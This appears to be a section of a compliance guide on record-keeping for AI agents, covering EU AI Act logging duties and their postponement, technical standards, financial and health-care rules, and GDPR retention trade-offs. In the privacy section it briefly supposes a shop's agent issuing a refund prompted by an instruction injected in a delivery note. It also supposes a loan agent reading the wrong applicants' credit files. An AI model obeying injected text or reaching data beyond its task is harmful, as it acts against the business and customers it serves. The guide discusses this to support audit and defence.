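Three articles govern the logs:

- Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime.
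- Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces, requires the provider to keep the logs under its control.
- The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on the deployer.

The bank and the software firm must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. They can't rely on the model provider's copy, because model providers usually keep records for at most about a month. The duty covers only logs "under their control", which can leave gaps. If the software firm runs the loan agent on its own servers and gives the bank only the decisions, the firm has to keep the logs and the bank may have few of its own.

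These duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July, postponed the logging duties without changing them. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market or in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

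The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit how Articles 12 and 19 apply to product systems where the product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases, so a maker of medical devices can't yet be sure which logging rules will apply to it.

### Does the Act require every tool call, or tamper-evident logs?

Some vendors present far more than Article 12 requires as the way to comply with it. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, for example, offers immutable records of every inference step, with hash chains, Merkle roots and signatures. Article 12 doesn't mention tool calls, hashes or signatures. Its only list of minimum contents applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match,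 and the people who verified the result.

Companies still have good reason to log many tool calls, because Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let deployers watch how it operates. A log of only the loan agent's final decisions would probably not meet this requirement, since nobody could tell from it that the agent had been reading the wrong applicants' credit files. But the required level of traceability depends on the system's purpose, so a company could reasonably leave out a call that only converts a date.

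The case for a tamper-evidence requirement is weaker. A company could protect its logs with access controls and backups and still meet the wording of Article 12. Hash chains and outside witnesses may be worth having because they give a regulator or court more reason to believe the log, but vendors shouldn't claim that the text of the law requires them.

Technical standards could settle some of this detail. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, have been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging. Under the Act, a company that follows a harmonised European standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, but only once the Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO certificate alone doesn't have this effect. The Omnibus gives delays in preparing standards as one reason for the new dates, and it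 requires the Commission to request more standards. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 12 and 26.

### Rules that follow from the agent's task

An agent's work may make it subject to record-keeping rules, whether or not the AI Act covers it. Under the second part of the Act's Article 26(6), quoted by the compliance software company Cyberday, financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

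Suppose the bank's loan agent refuses an application on 1 March 2028, and the applicant complains on 1 November. The model provider's 30-day retention period ended on 31 March, and the AI Act's six-month minimum ended on 1 September. But if the bank's rules require it to keep loan files for five years, and those files include the agent's log, the bank must still have the log. A reviewer can use it to check which credit record the agent retrieved and whether an employee approved the refusal. If the bank had been using the agent unchanged since before December 2027, the Act's logging duties wouldn't apply, but the bank's other record-keeping rules would.

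Health care adds restrictions on where information may go. Anthropic offers a separate arrangement for organisations covered by HIPAA, the US law on health information. The arrangement relies on encryption, access controls and audit logging instead of immediate deletion, and it excludes Claude Managed Agents. Anthropic caches the schemas for strict tool calls separately from messages, without the same protection, and tells customers to keep patient information out of those schemas. A hospital therefore shouldn't list patients' names as the permitted values in a tool, the way a shop can list a customer's order numbers in a refund tool. It would have to check the name in the harness instead.

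### Privacy against completeness

A full transcript of the refund contains the customer's message, the order entry and perhaps a home address. Over a year, the shop's transcripts could also include complaints about illnesses, employees' remarks and passwords that customers typed by mistake. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to use only the personal data they need and to keep it only for as long as they need it. The Omnibus confirms that the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force.

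The six-month minimum for high-risk systems gives companies a reason to keep logs that long. The data protection blog datenschutz notizen treats this minimum as a baseline for retention schedules. The shop's agent isn't high-risk, so the shop would have to justify keeping its logs on other grounds, such as accounting duties or the need to resolve disputes.

The argument for keeping everything is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. If the shop removes free text from order entries to protect customers, it also removes the delivery note that contained an injected instruction. A later reviewer would find a well-formed refund call and no sign of what prompted it. The argument against keeping everything is that any stored transcript can leak, and most refunds never lead to a dispute. The people in the transcripts bear much of that risk, while the operator gets most of the benefit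 of keeping them.

Hashing the arguments works best when another system keeps the same data. The payment service logs the order number and the amount, so a reviewer can rebuild the refund call's arguments, hash them and compare the result with the harness's entry. The customer's message usually has no second copy, so its hash is of little use once the shop deletes the text. The GDPR still applies to hashed data if the shop can link the hash to a person.

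Separate encrypted storage preserves the text itself. If the harness uses a different key to encrypt each transcript, the shop can erase a transcript, including its backups, by destroying its key. Accidentally losing that key would also destroy the evidence.

Restricting who can read records reduces the harm of keeping them. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it retains under its 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in particular cases, such as after a conversation is flagged, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. A small business may find this hard to copy, since the same person may run the agent, control access to the records and answer complaints.

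For a 40-dollar refund, it makes more sense to keep some parts of the record longer than others. The shop could keep the amount, refund number, policy decision and approval for as long as it keeps its accounts, and the encrypted transcript for a few months, long enough for most complaints to arrive. If a customer disputes the refund before then, the shop has to suspend deletion of that run's records and quickly ask the model provider and the payment company to preserve whatever they still hold.
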